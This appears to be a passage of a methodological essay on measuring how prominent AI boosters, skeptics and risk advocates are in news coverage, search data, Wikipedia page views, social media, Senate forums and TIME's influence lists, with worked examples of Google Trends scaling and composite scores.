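The only series for 2025 and 2026 is in Sanchis's report for CARMA, which tracks 16 narratives monthly from January 2025 to June 2026, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI bubble". The chart does not give monthly values for either, so their shares cannot be taken from it. Neither was among the four leading narratives of early 2026, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race.

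### Who wrote about long-term risk in Sweden

Opinion pages may give extinction more room than news pages do. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024) searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Long-term risk was central to the argument in 11 of these, or 15%. That category covers hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence, so the share for extinction alone may be lower.

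| Authors' affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Industry and academia | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

(The totals here are the sums of the rows. The paper's own totals for the last four groups differ from them by one or two articles.)

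Academics wrote most of the articles about long-term risk, but no computer scientist wrote any of them. These academics worked in mathematics, economics, philosophy, neuroscience, data science and physics. The computer scientists in the sample nearly always wrote about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition.

One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles. Counting ideas does not remove the problem of concentration, because one persistent writer can account for a third of an idea's appearances. Researchers should therefore report the number of different authors alongside the number of articles.

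The three coders divided the articles among themselves, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between them. Moa Johansson, a co-author of the paper, had co-written two of the 74 articles, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Bruinsma and colleagues disclosed this and had other coders classify both articles.

### How often the news doubts what AI can do

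Doubt about AI's capability is harder to find in these studies, partly because language models were bad at recognizing it. Allaham and colleagues had one category for AI's poor performance and another for false or low-quality output. GPT-4o found only about half of the cases in the broader groups containing these categories, so the main results exclude those groups.

The hand-sorted sample still allows a rough comparison. Of the 1,060 summaries, 1.9% were about poor performance and 5.1% about false or low-quality output, for a total of 7%, while 3.6% were about existential risk. By this measure, reports that AI does not work properly were about twice as common as reports that it might end civilization. But not all reports of AI failures amount to skepticism, since a reporter can describe a chatbot's invented legal citation without saying that its makers overstate what it can do.

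The same three researchers used a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covers 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries. One of its seven categories, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", averages 19% of articles over the whole sample and ranges from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel.

This category combines the central claims of two opposing camps. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, AI with dangerous capabilities, and AI that fails because it isn't capable enough. Left-wing American outlets tended to write about the failures, for example that ChatGPT lacks a moral compass and has crude safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might annihilate humanity. The 19% therefore doesn't separate extinction risk from doubt about capability.

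GPT-4o's labels for this category matched the human labels perfectly in a test on 300 summaries. This shows that the model applied the category as the researchers intended, though the category may not suit someone else's question. A researcher who wanted a figure for each idea could rerun the classification with the subcategories, which already separate the two.

Vicsek and colleagues measured doubt about AI's capabilities most directly. They took articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph, and three graduate students coded them for 40 features. Agreement between the students was generally above 0.8. AI's shortcomings were the most common negative point, appearing in 53% of the articles, while mass job losses appeared in only five articles.

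But 57% of the articles said that AI was fast, capable or worked well, so some must have said both. Most articles contained neither hype rhetoric, meaning grand promises such as a comparison with the discovery of fire, nor disappointment rhetoric, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Disappointment was more common than hype. It could also take up a whole article, such as a *New York Times* piece on the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson, while hype was often confined to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry.

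These results describe coverage of much weaker systems, from before ChatGPT, and should not be used to judge today's.

CARMA's tracking of the "AI bubble" narrative comes closest to a recent measure of the skeptics' case, but it covers only the financial part. The company also charts eleven kinds of objection to AI, led by ethical concerns (32%) and job losses (13%). Neither extinction nor poor performance is on the list.

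### Caution is a broader idea

Some studies measure whether coverage is cautious or negative, but much cautious or negative coverage has nothing to do with any camp. Piper and Pearman collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their abstract describes 12,924 articles about AI, but only 8,924 are mainly about it. The other 4,000 matched the search and serve as a comparison group.

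A moral counted as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "trust". The coefficients, averaged over the two models, imply cautionary morals in about 58% of North American articles, 47% of Middle Eastern ones, 42% of Indian ones and 39% of Chinese ones.

The list contains no word for extinction or for doubt about capability. It omits "skepticism", even though that was one of the keywords most typical of North American articles. It does include "trust", which can also appear in favorable stories, such as one about a hospital that trusts its new AI system. CARMA treats "AI as a trusted partner" as positive, so the same article could count as cautious in one study and positive in the other.

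Piper and Pearman argue that North American newspapers are cautious about AI mostly because their coverage is negative in general. About 33% of the newspapers' AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, and their comparison articles were even more negative, at 41%. Adjusting for negative sentiment reduced the regional difference in caution from 15.1 to 5.0 points.

This argument has two weaknesses. Under the published prompts, the models had to rate how each article represented *AI*, even when the article was about something else. If they followed the prompts, their ratings do not measure a newspaper's general tone. Negativity toward AI is also part of what makes an article about AI cautious, so adjusting for it would shrink the difference whatever caused it.

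### Is coverage mostly uncritical, or mostly alarmist?

| Study | Extinction | Caution, costs or negative tone | Doubt about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 2022–24 | 7.2% of articles reporting harms | Harms in 38% of all articles collected | 7% of hand-sorted harms |
| *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, 2022–24 | Not measured separately | Harms in 40% of all articles collected | Not measured separately |
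| Vicsek, 2021–22 | "A few" of 208 articles | Mainly costs in 37% | 53% |
| Piper and Pearman, 2022–24 | Not measured | Cautionary moral in 58% (North America) | Not measured |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2000–23 | 15% of opinion articles, with other long-term risks | Some risk in 57% | Not measured |
| Sanchis, Jan.–June 2026 | Charted without values | Negative tone in 28% | "AI bubble" charted without values |

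Several results support the claim that coverage is mostly uncritical. In both studies that searched for harms, about six in ten articles reported none. CARMA rated 47% of coverage in the first half of 2026 as positive and 28% as negative, and found that opportunities outnumbered risks by 67% to 33%. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%.

That last lead depends on *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most favorable. If the three newspapers were weighted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

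A positive article can still be critical, since a reporter may check a company's claim carefully and find it true. The more direct test is whether articles mention drawbacks. Only 18% of those in the three newspapers described benefits without drawbacks, so the charge of uncritical coverage fits those newspapers badly. It may be fairer for the press as a whole, but the larger studies measured tone and harms, and nobody checked whether reporters had questioned what companies told them.

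The claim that coverage is mostly alarmist has less support. Extinction appeared in about 3% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, and even among articles about harms it appeared far less often than jobs, politics and privacy. Jensen Huang's figure of 90% for doom and pessimism is much too high if it was about the news. The nearest figure in the table is the 58% for caution in North America, which includes stories about fairness and trust.

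Boosters are right that coverage has become more negative. By CARMA's count, the negative share rose from 13% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026. CARMA attributes the increase to factors including lawsuits, misinformation, AI in warfare and fears about jobs, so the increase is not evidence that risk advocates now dominate the news.

None of these studies covers the wave of warnings in September 2026. Coverage may well have been alarmist that month, though it was not in the years before. A researcher could check by randomly sampling AI articles from the same outlets for that September and for a quieter month, and having two people record whether each article mentions extinction, whether it supports the idea and who brings it up.

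## Search interest, page views, followers and subscribers

News archives show which people and ideas journalists presented to the public, but not whether anyone was interested. Researchers can gauge that interest from whom people search for, whose Wikipedia articles they open, whom they follow and which posts they view. These figures are easy to look up, but readers can easily misinterpret them because each measures something different. For example, Google Trends, probably the best-known source, doesn't report the number of searches.

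### What a Google Trends score means

Google Trends charts how popular a search is over time, using what Google describes as a random sample of Google and YouTube searches. It divides the searches for a name by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on the chart becomes 100 and every other point is relative to it, according to a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists.

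A score of 50 means half the peak popularity, whether the peak was ten thousand searches or ten million. Two people on separate charts can both reach 100 even if one is a thousand times as famous.

Scores also depend on the dates the chart covers. Suppose that "AI extinction" scores between 60 and 100 on a chart of August 2026. If the researcher adds September, and the phrase's peak that month was 50 times as high as its August peak, the August scores shrink to 1 or 2. Interest in August then looks negligible, although the searches made that month haven't changed.

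Some of Google's adjustments to its search data matter most for little-known people. According to the Google Trends FAQ, Google shows a 0 for anything that very few people search for, and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. A sudden bump for an obscure skeptic may come entirely from these fluctuations. Google also warns there that a spike does not mean a subject is "popular" or "winning", only that many people looked it up. A search for Gary Marcus counts the same whether the person admires him or wants to mock him.

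### Comparing a celebrity with a little-known critic

Rounding is a serious problem when one person is far more famous than another. In this invented example, search interest in three people peaks in the same week.

| Person (invented data) | Searches that week | Score when all three are compared | Score without Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 1,000,000 | 100 | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 20,000 | 2 | 100 |
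| Emily Bender | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |

Bender would score 0.1 in the first comparison, but the chart rounds it to 0. If four times as many people searched for her the next week, the chart would still show 0. A reader could easily conclude that nobody searches for her.

The researcher cannot see the numbers of searches, but can estimate the gap by using Hinton as a link. Hinton has 2% of Musk's searches, and Bender has 5% of Hinton's:

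0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

Musk gets about 1,000 times as many searches as Bender. This comparison is valid only if both charts cover the same place and dates and the researcher reads the scores for the same week.

Rounding makes this result imprecise. Hinton's 2 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and Bender's 5 anything from 4.5 to 5.5, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 730 to about 1,480. Using two linking names, each about a tenth as popular as the one before, gives three scores of about 10. Rounding affects these scores much less, and the range narrows to between about 860 and 1,170. But every extra chart adds some sampling error, so it is worth repeating the comparison on several days and averaging the results.

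Linking doesn't help if Google shows a 0 for Bender even when she is compared with someone equally obscure, because that means too few people searched for her to produce a figure.

### Search terms and topics

Google Trends lets users choose between a search term and a topic. A search term covers searches that contain the words the user typed. A topic covers searches that Google recognizes as being about the same person or subject, including misspellings and searches in other languages. A topic for Yann LeCun should pick up Korean searches for 얀 르쿤, which the English search term would miss. Topics also help distinguish people who share a name, such as the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan and the basketball player Michael Jordan.

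Topics are usually better for comparing people across countries, but users have to trust Google's sorting because they can't inspect the individual searches. Some little-known people may not have a topic. If anyone on the list lacks one, the researcher should use search terms for everybody, because comparing one person's topic with another's search term favors the person with the topic.

The same applies to ideas. Comparing the search term "AI bubble" with the topic of existential risk would work poorly, because the term covers a single English phrase, while the topic could include dozens of differently worded searches about whether AI will kill everyone.

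### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia avoids the rounding problem because it publishes daily view counts for each article. If the article about one person gets a million views and the article about another gets a thousand, both numbers are visible. But one reader can open an article several times, so the view count can exceed the number of readers.

Automated visits are one source of error in page-view counts. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center study (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports that bots and other software produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, compared with about 185 billion by people in an average year. Wikipedia lets researchers exclude traffic that it recognizes as automated. The Pew team also dropped any article with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because such extremes suggest bots.

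Some misleading page views come from real people. The article on Cleopatra had inflated page views because Google's voice assistant suggested her as an example query. The article on the photographer Ansel Adams had so many mobile views that the editors of an annual ranking excluded it as suspicious. The cause was a mystery for five years, until The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reported in November 2026 that demonstration devices in Apple Stores have the article in a preloaded reading list, and shoppers tap on it.

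Page views are also becoming a worse guide to interest over time. In October 2025, the foundation that runs Wikipedia reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and attributed the drop to generative AI and AI search summaries. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that Google's AI summaries had reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes that measure. A small fall in someone's page views between 2024 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that fewer people were curious about them. Comparing people in the same month avoids most of this problem.

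Language also affects page-view counts. About half of all Wikipedia views are of the English edition. China has blocked the site since 2019, so page views are almost useless for measuring who is well known there.

One event can account for most of a person's yearly page views. In Wolfram's (2026) charts of the most-viewed people of 2025, nearly all had a large peak after a news event. Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could end the human race, had the most-viewed article on English Wikipedia in March 2018, the month he died, with 12.2 million views. A researcher who added those views to the risk advocates' total would be counting people who came because of his death or his work on black holes.

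The median number of daily views is a better measure of lasting interest than the average, because a few extraordinary days barely change it. Donald Trump's article has had nearly 300 million views in about ten years, an average of roughly 80,000 a day. But it gets just under 45,000 a day outside the big political events, according to Seets and colleagues.

### Why audience figures do not add up

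Adding up the audience figures of a camp's members usually gives a meaningless total, because the figures have different units. A follower is an account whose owner once clicked a button. A newsletter subscriber is an email address on a list, and a paying subscriber is normally already on that list. A view is an event that one person can repeat many times. Watch time is measured in hours.

Suppose a newsletter has 80,000 subscribers, 3,000 of whom pay, and people open the four issues it sends in a month a total of 120,000 times. Adding these numbers gives an "audience" of 203,000, although no more than 80,000 addresses received the newsletter. Paying subscribers are counted at least twice, and someone who opened all four issues is counted at least five times.

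A podcast app may download episodes that nobody plays, and video sites differ in how long someone has to watch before it counts as a view.

Ranking writers by total reading time instead of views can reverse their order. If 30,000 people spend 20 minutes on each issue of a weekly newsletter, they spend 520,000 hours a year reading it. A post with 169 million views of two seconds each gets about 94,000 hours. These reading times are made up, but they show why a newsletter writer with a modest list may get more of the public's attention over a year than someone who goes viral once.

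Audiences also overlap. If one skeptic has 80,000 subscribers and another has 50,000, together they reach between 80,000 people, if everyone on the smaller list is also on the larger one, and 130,000, if no one is on both. Since people who enjoy one critic of AI are likely to enjoy others, the total may well be closer to the lower figure. Measuring the overlap would require the owners' subscriber lists or a survey of readers.

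Follower counts include people who stopped using the site years ago, which favors accounts that were popular early. They may also include fake accounts. The median number of views on someone's last 20 or 30 posts, ideally excluding any they paid to promote, is a better measure of their current audience.

Musk controls X, where much of this argument takes place, and owns a stake in an AI company. X decides which posts to recommend and what counts as a view, so he can influence the rules that determine both his own numbers and his rivals'. This isn't evidence that he has changed them in his favor, but a comparison that relies on X alone will not convince his critics. Any comparison that includes him should use at least one measure he doesn't control, such as Wikipedia page views.

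Musk's fame from outside AI is also harder to filter out here than in a news archive, because researchers can't check why each person followed him the way they can check what an article is about. The closest substitute is to compare views of his posts about AI with views of other people's posts about AI, but many people will see his posts only because they followed him for something else.

### Published figures for six people

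| Person | Camp | Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Zitron | Skeptic | Newsletter subscribers | 80,000 | Spring 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | Risk advocate | Views of his resignation post on X | 169 million | Sept. 13, 2026 |
| Jan Leike | Risk advocate | Views of his resignation post on X | 6.1 million | Post from May 2024 |
| Mrinank Sharma | Risk advocate | Views of his resignation post on X | About 1 million | Feb. 2026 |
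| Stephen Hawking | Risk advocate | English Wikipedia views in one month | 12.2 million | March 2018 |
| Elon Musk | Booster and risk advocate | English Wikipedia views in ten years | Under 300 million | Dec. 2025 |

This table cannot show which camp has the largest audience. It includes only one skeptic and nobody who is purely a booster, and only the figures for the three resignation posts use the same measure. Musk's figure is just an upper limit. His article is among the most viewed of the past decade, but Trump's ranks first, with nearly 300 million views.

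The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that Zitron's newsletter "reportedly" has 80,000 subscribers. The figure is secondhand, and the article does not say how many subscribers pay. Zitron also writes for *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, so many of his readers probably do not subscribe to the newsletter.

The same article shows why a large audience is not evidence of good judgment. In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI was at or past its peak and could not do much more than it already did. AI then improved faster than in the previous two years, but Zitron still became more prominent.

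A proper comparison would record the same measures on the same day for two or three people from each camp. Follower counts are on people's public profiles, and many newsletters display their number of subscribers. If the only figure comes from a fan site or an old interview, the researcher should leave the cell empty. They should also mark whether an empty cell means they found no trustworthy figure or never looked for one. Otherwise, readers may mistake a gap in the research for a lack of followers.

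### The peak after Coxon's resignation

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) soon reported over 115 million. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the count was over 150 million by the afternoon of September 10. The highest figure, 169 million on September 13, comes from a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). It fits the earlier reports, so there is little reason to doubt it.

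These are counts of views, but several journalists reported them as counts of people. Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in the same magazine, first gave the number correctly as views but later called it "over 100 million accounts on X".

X's *About view counts* shows that a post can have more views than viewers. Any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, including the author, and someone who sees it on a computer and then on a phone adds two. The definition sets no minimum time, so scrolling past the post is apparently enough. If the average person saw Coxon's post three times, its 169 million views would have come from about 56 million people.

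X also doesn't count views of posts embedded in other websites, and it can't count people who saw a screenshot or heard about the resignation on television. The number of people who came across Coxon's warning could therefore be higher or lower than 169 million.

Comparisons with earlier resignations are more reliable because they use the same kind of figure. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's post about leaving OpenAI, and about 169 times as many as Sharma's about leaving Anthropic. The gap with Sharma's post is smaller for reposts. Coxon's had 164,000 after five days, about 33 times the roughly 5,000 that Sharma's had in its first 48 hours. Sharma's post therefore had about five times as many reposts per view, perhaps because Coxon's reached far beyond the people who already cared about the subject.

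The view count does not explain why the post spread. According to paddo, it spread because senior people agreed with it, above all Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centers, and says people tend to find claims more plausible the more often they hear them. He adds that repetition can have this effect for true and false claims alike, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

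Coxon's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other events that day. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. If searches for "AI extinction" jumped on September 9, some of them probably came from Rogan's listeners.

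### Did the interest last?

Total views can never fall, so new views per day are a better measure of whether people are losing interest. Coxon's post gained about 115 million views in roughly its first day, 35 million in the next, and then about 7 million a day until September 13. Most people who were going to see it had done so within two days.

It is unclear whether people kept looking up AI risk. According to The Signpost, none of the ten most-viewed articles on English Wikipedia in the week of October 25–31, seven weeks after the post, was about AI or anyone in the three camps. The article on the actor Patrick Stewart, who had just died, came first with 4.7 million views, and the tenth article had 811,231. AI risk could still have been several times as popular as in August without getting near the top ten.

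The article on Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, shows how large such a lasting increase can be. It had nearly 15 million views on September 10, 2025, the day someone killed him, compared with 5.2 million in all the years before. In the week of September 21–27, it had 2.3 million, as Igordebraga, Shuipzv3 and colleagues (2025), in *One click after another*, reported. That is about 330,000 a day, or 2% of the peak, so interest seems to have collapsed. But even if the article had collected all of its earlier views in just two years, it would have averaged only about 7,000 a day. Two weeks after the killing, it was still getting more than 40 times as many. (His memorial service took place that week, which must have helped.)

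A Google Trends chart with the same numbers would show 0 before the killing, 100 on the day and 2 afterwards. The lasting increase would be almost invisible, and if it had been only tenfold, the before and after values would both have rounded to 0.

To check for a lasting rise in interest after Coxon's post, a researcher could compare the median daily views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI in the four weeks before September 8 with the median in late October and early November. The general article on artificial intelligence would serve as a control. If views of both articles had doubled, the likely cause would be growing interest in AI as a whole.

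With Google Trends, the researcher should make separate charts for August and late October so that the September peak doesn't flatten both. Each chart should also include a search whose popularity hardly changes, such as "dog", because Google Trends scales each chart separately. If "AI extinction" had 1% as many searches as "dog" in August and 3% as many in late October, interest roughly tripled. Because scores are rounded, a score of 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so a less popular reference word would give a more precise answer.

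## Speaking invitations and rankings of influential people

The public usually sees only the speaking invitations that people accept. Suppose organizers invite a skeptic 40 times and a risk advocate 15 times, and each speaks at ten events. Counting appearances makes them look equally sought after, although the skeptic received almost three times as many invitations. A researcher can ask speakers how many invitations they declined, but speakers may misremember or exaggerate to seem popular. Without their answers, the researcher can report only appearances.

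### How to count appearances

The researcher should choose the events in advance, as with the list of names, using a rule such as "every official international AI summit since 2023".

The next step is to save each programme twice, when the organizers publish it and after the event, because speakers are added and drop out. Salesforce's speaker page for a 2026 conference ends with "More speakers coming soon". Jensen Huang withdrew from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 after organizers had promoted him, and Bill Gates withdrew later, according to The News' *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints*. Counting from the early programme would give boosters a speech that Huang never gave. Comparing the two versions is still useful, because outsiders can see few other declined invitations.

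Keynotes and panel seats need separate counts. The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) reports that the Indian summit had over 3,250 speakers in more than 500 sessions. Twenty chief executives on the main stage would be only 0.6% of those speakers, no matter how much attention they got.

At the 2025 AI for Good summit, run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, 37 of the 82 centre-stage speakers (45%) came from industry, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *AI for Good [Appearance?]*. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) repeats this figure but describes it as almost half of the summit's speakers coming from technology companies. The (45%) count covered only the centre stage, and the other stages may have had a different mix.

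Abeba Birhane, who wrote the lab's post, was a keynote speaker at the summit and says that the organizers censored her talk. She is on both Gary Marcus's and Riley's lists of skeptics, so a count of speakers would include her as a skeptic who gave a keynote but would not show the censorship she alleges. The ITU said in a reply, printed with Birhane's account on the news site Coda Story, that all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints.

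Weighting appearances by audience makes sense only if the size of the audience in the room is known. The Indian summit recorded 600,000 participants, but Alanoca and Okolo describe a panel with two prominent critics of the industry, Alondra Nelson and Karen Hao, that organizers put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Giving that panel an equal share of the 600,000 would be worse than not weighting at all.

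The researcher should record who sponsored each event and whether the sponsors' employees spoke. TIME magazine's dinner for its 2026 list of influential people in AI had three main sponsors, Deloitte, Booking.com and Cognizant. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, reports that the announced speakers included the chief executives of Deloitte Consulting, Cognizant and Booking.com's parent company. This doesn't prove that the sponsors bought the speaking slots, but the researcher should publish totals with and without sponsors' speakers.

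Some organizations also apply for a place. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, invited companies, universities and nonprofits to propose their own official events before the summit. The hosts may have chosen speakers from their own staff.

### Why people are missing from a programme

Some critics choose not to attend. In an essay on the Indian summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether groups trying to hold technology companies to account should take part, since such summits may distract from local campaigns. If skeptics refuse to attend, their absence doesn't show that organizers ignored them.

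Others cannot afford to go. Alanoca and Okolo warn about cost and visas for the next summit, in Geneva. A newsletter writer may need the organizer to pay for a flight that a chief executive's company would cover. Speaking fees can have the opposite effect, drawing a well-known critic to paid corporate events over unpaid academic ones. Dates also affect who can attend, and the Indian summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

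An event's purpose affects the count of speaking invitations most directly. The official AI summits began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety, which later gave way to "action" and then "impact" (AI Now Institute, 2026). With that change, risk advocates would probably have lost speaking places even if organizers respected them as much as before.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, four US senators hosted nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. The Senate AI Working Group later published the names and employers of all participants. The following table sorts the 174 seats by employer. It is based on a single reading of the list, so another coder might classify a few seats differently.

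| Listed employer | First forum | Other eight forums | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 16 | 52 | 68 | 39% |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and professional bodies | 8 | 48 | 56 | 32% |
| Universities and research institutes | 1 | 19 | 20 | 11% |
| Labor unions | 3 | 13 | 16 | 9% |
| Business associations | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5% |
| Current and former officials | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3% |
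| All | 31 | 143 | 174 | |

Companies and business associations had 61% of the seats at the first forum, but 41% at the others. The first forum, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, was also the most famous, so counting only that one would overstate the role of business in the series.

Even the number of participants is uncertain. Five people attended twice, so 169 people filled the 174 seats, but Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests. The difference probably comes from the first forum, where Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 people instead of 31. That day's official list names two people from each of nine organizations, such as Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg from Meta. Counting only one from each of these gives 22, and adding the 143 seats at the other forums gives 165.

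The two lists also differ on who represented a service workers' union and an association of trial lawyers, and on some people's employers. The official list gives Michèle Flournoy's think tank, while Miller puts her consulting firm first. The table counts Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a nonprofit speaker because the official list gives only the policy group he chairs.

### From employers to camps

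Assigning most of the 169 people to a camp would require more research. The next table uses only the views reported in Miller's tracker and the public positions already described for people such as Altman and Huang.

| Camp | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 2 | Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang |
| Booster and risk advocate | 2 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk |
| Risk advocate | 4 | Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark |
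| Skeptic | 1 | Arvind Narayanan |
| Not classified | 160 | |

About 95% of the participants remain unclassified. Many submitted written statements, which a researcher could use to classify some of them. But others, such as the state officials who discussed election deepfakes, may never have taken a position on whether AI is overhyped or could cause a catastrophe.

Working for a company does not make a speaker a booster. Counting everyone from a company as one would raise the boosters' seats from four (2%) to 68 (39%), but those seats would include Rick Beato, a musician whose listed employer is his own recording studio. They would also include Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Miller's publication that she wanted regulation to protect people and not just corporations.

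The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", nearly produced the classification directly. Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking all 17 participants how likely they thought doom was. Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a probability in double digits. According to Russell, several others said zero, and they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. The Senate did not publish the answers, which would have let a researcher compare 17 people's replies to the same question. Russell's summary is weaker evidence because he is a risk advocate describing his opponents.

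This forum also shows how much an event's purpose matters. Three of the six risk advocates were there, and they would have been missing from the table if the researcher had excluded the forum as a special case.

Audience figures are rare, but some exist for the Senate forums. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, although they were not allowed to ask questions. Only two senators besides the four hosts are listed for the eighth, and they may not have stayed throughout. Altman, Musk and Huang therefore each spoke to about 11 times as many senators at the first forum as Bengio, Bourgon and Russell did at the eighth, yet both groups would score three in a count of seats.

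An invitation did not guarantee much speaking time. The fourth forum gave 16 people two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each before subtracting any time the senators used. People in the room told Miller's publication that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, said there was no time to return to the effects of AI in banking.

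Podcasts are easier to count, because a guest usually has most of an episode and old episodes stay online. A researcher could take the three most popular general-interest shows on a fixed date, list every guest from the previous year and keep the episodes with a substantial discussion of AI. The number of guests and the hours they spoke about AI should be in separate columns. Otherwise, a three-hour interview in which Musk spends ten minutes on AI would count as much as Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's show in September 2026. Repeat guests should be treated the same way as people who attended two Senate forums.

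### Editors' lists

Since 2023, TIME has published an annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI, chosen by editors rather than by measuring influence. For the 2025 list, staff spent months on research and asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for recommendations, according to TIME (2025). The State of AI points out that this process partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. It reports no sign that sponsors affected the choices in 2026.

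A list of influential people can also include some for their power over the technology and others for their visibility. The State of AI contrasts Liang Mong Song, who helps run China's leading chipmaker and whose decisions limit what the country can produce, with Paris Hilton, whose remarks about AI reach a very large audience.

Huang is missing from the 2026 list, although he was on all three earlier ones. Nvidia's only representative is its head of sustainability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026). The editors more likely left Huang out because they prefer new names than because he had lost influence, since Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings in American history. The subtitle of *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) refers to "the best new additions", and only 16 people on the 2025 list had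 been on an earlier one, according to Particle News' *TIME unveils 2025 TIME100 AI, naming 100 people shaping artificial intelligence* (2025).

Readers still infer trends from such omissions. Вильтовский (2026), in *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, took the absence of Huang, Zuckerberg and two others to mean that attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. The State of AI drew nearly the opposite conclusion because the same list includes so many people who make chips or run data centers.

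TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) is no easier to sort by camp than the Senate's list. Its "Leaders" category has 26 people, and 25 of them work for companies, but one of those 25 is A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, whose company is suing OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is also on the list, told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence", which makes him a critic of the industry, but a risk advocate rather than a skeptic.

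A numbered ranking can look more scientific than it is. In June 2026, Everything-PR (2026), a communications website, ranked 100 people who it says shape the answers AI systems give, with Altman first, Musk second and Huang third. In its announcement, the site says that inclusion is editorial and names three filters, such as "active in 2026", but it gives no formula for the order. Everything-PR has the same owners as a public relations firm, though it says it takes no payment for inclusion. It groups Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Marcus under "Critics & Theorists", so the size of that group cannot show whether skeptics or risk advocates are more prominent.

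### How a composite score works

Some commercial rankings do use a formula to combine several measures into one score. Typically, the company puts each measure on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. With two measures, the calculation might be:

score = 100 × [w × (followers ÷ highest follower count) + (1 − w) × (articles ÷ highest article count)]

Here w is the weight given to followers, between 0 and 1. The following invented example applies three versions of the formula to three people.

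| Person (invented data) | Followers | Articles | Equal weights | 40% followers, 60% articles | Equal weights, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 10,000,000 | 100 | **55.0** | 46.0 | 83.3 |
| Skeptic | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50.5 | **60.4** | 85.7 |
| Risk advocate | 1,000,000 | 600 | 35.0 | 40.0 | **89.2** |

Each of the three comes first once. With equal weights, the booster wins because of a huge following. Moving ten percentage points of weight from followers to articles puts the skeptic first. (The two are level when followers have a weight of about 48%.)

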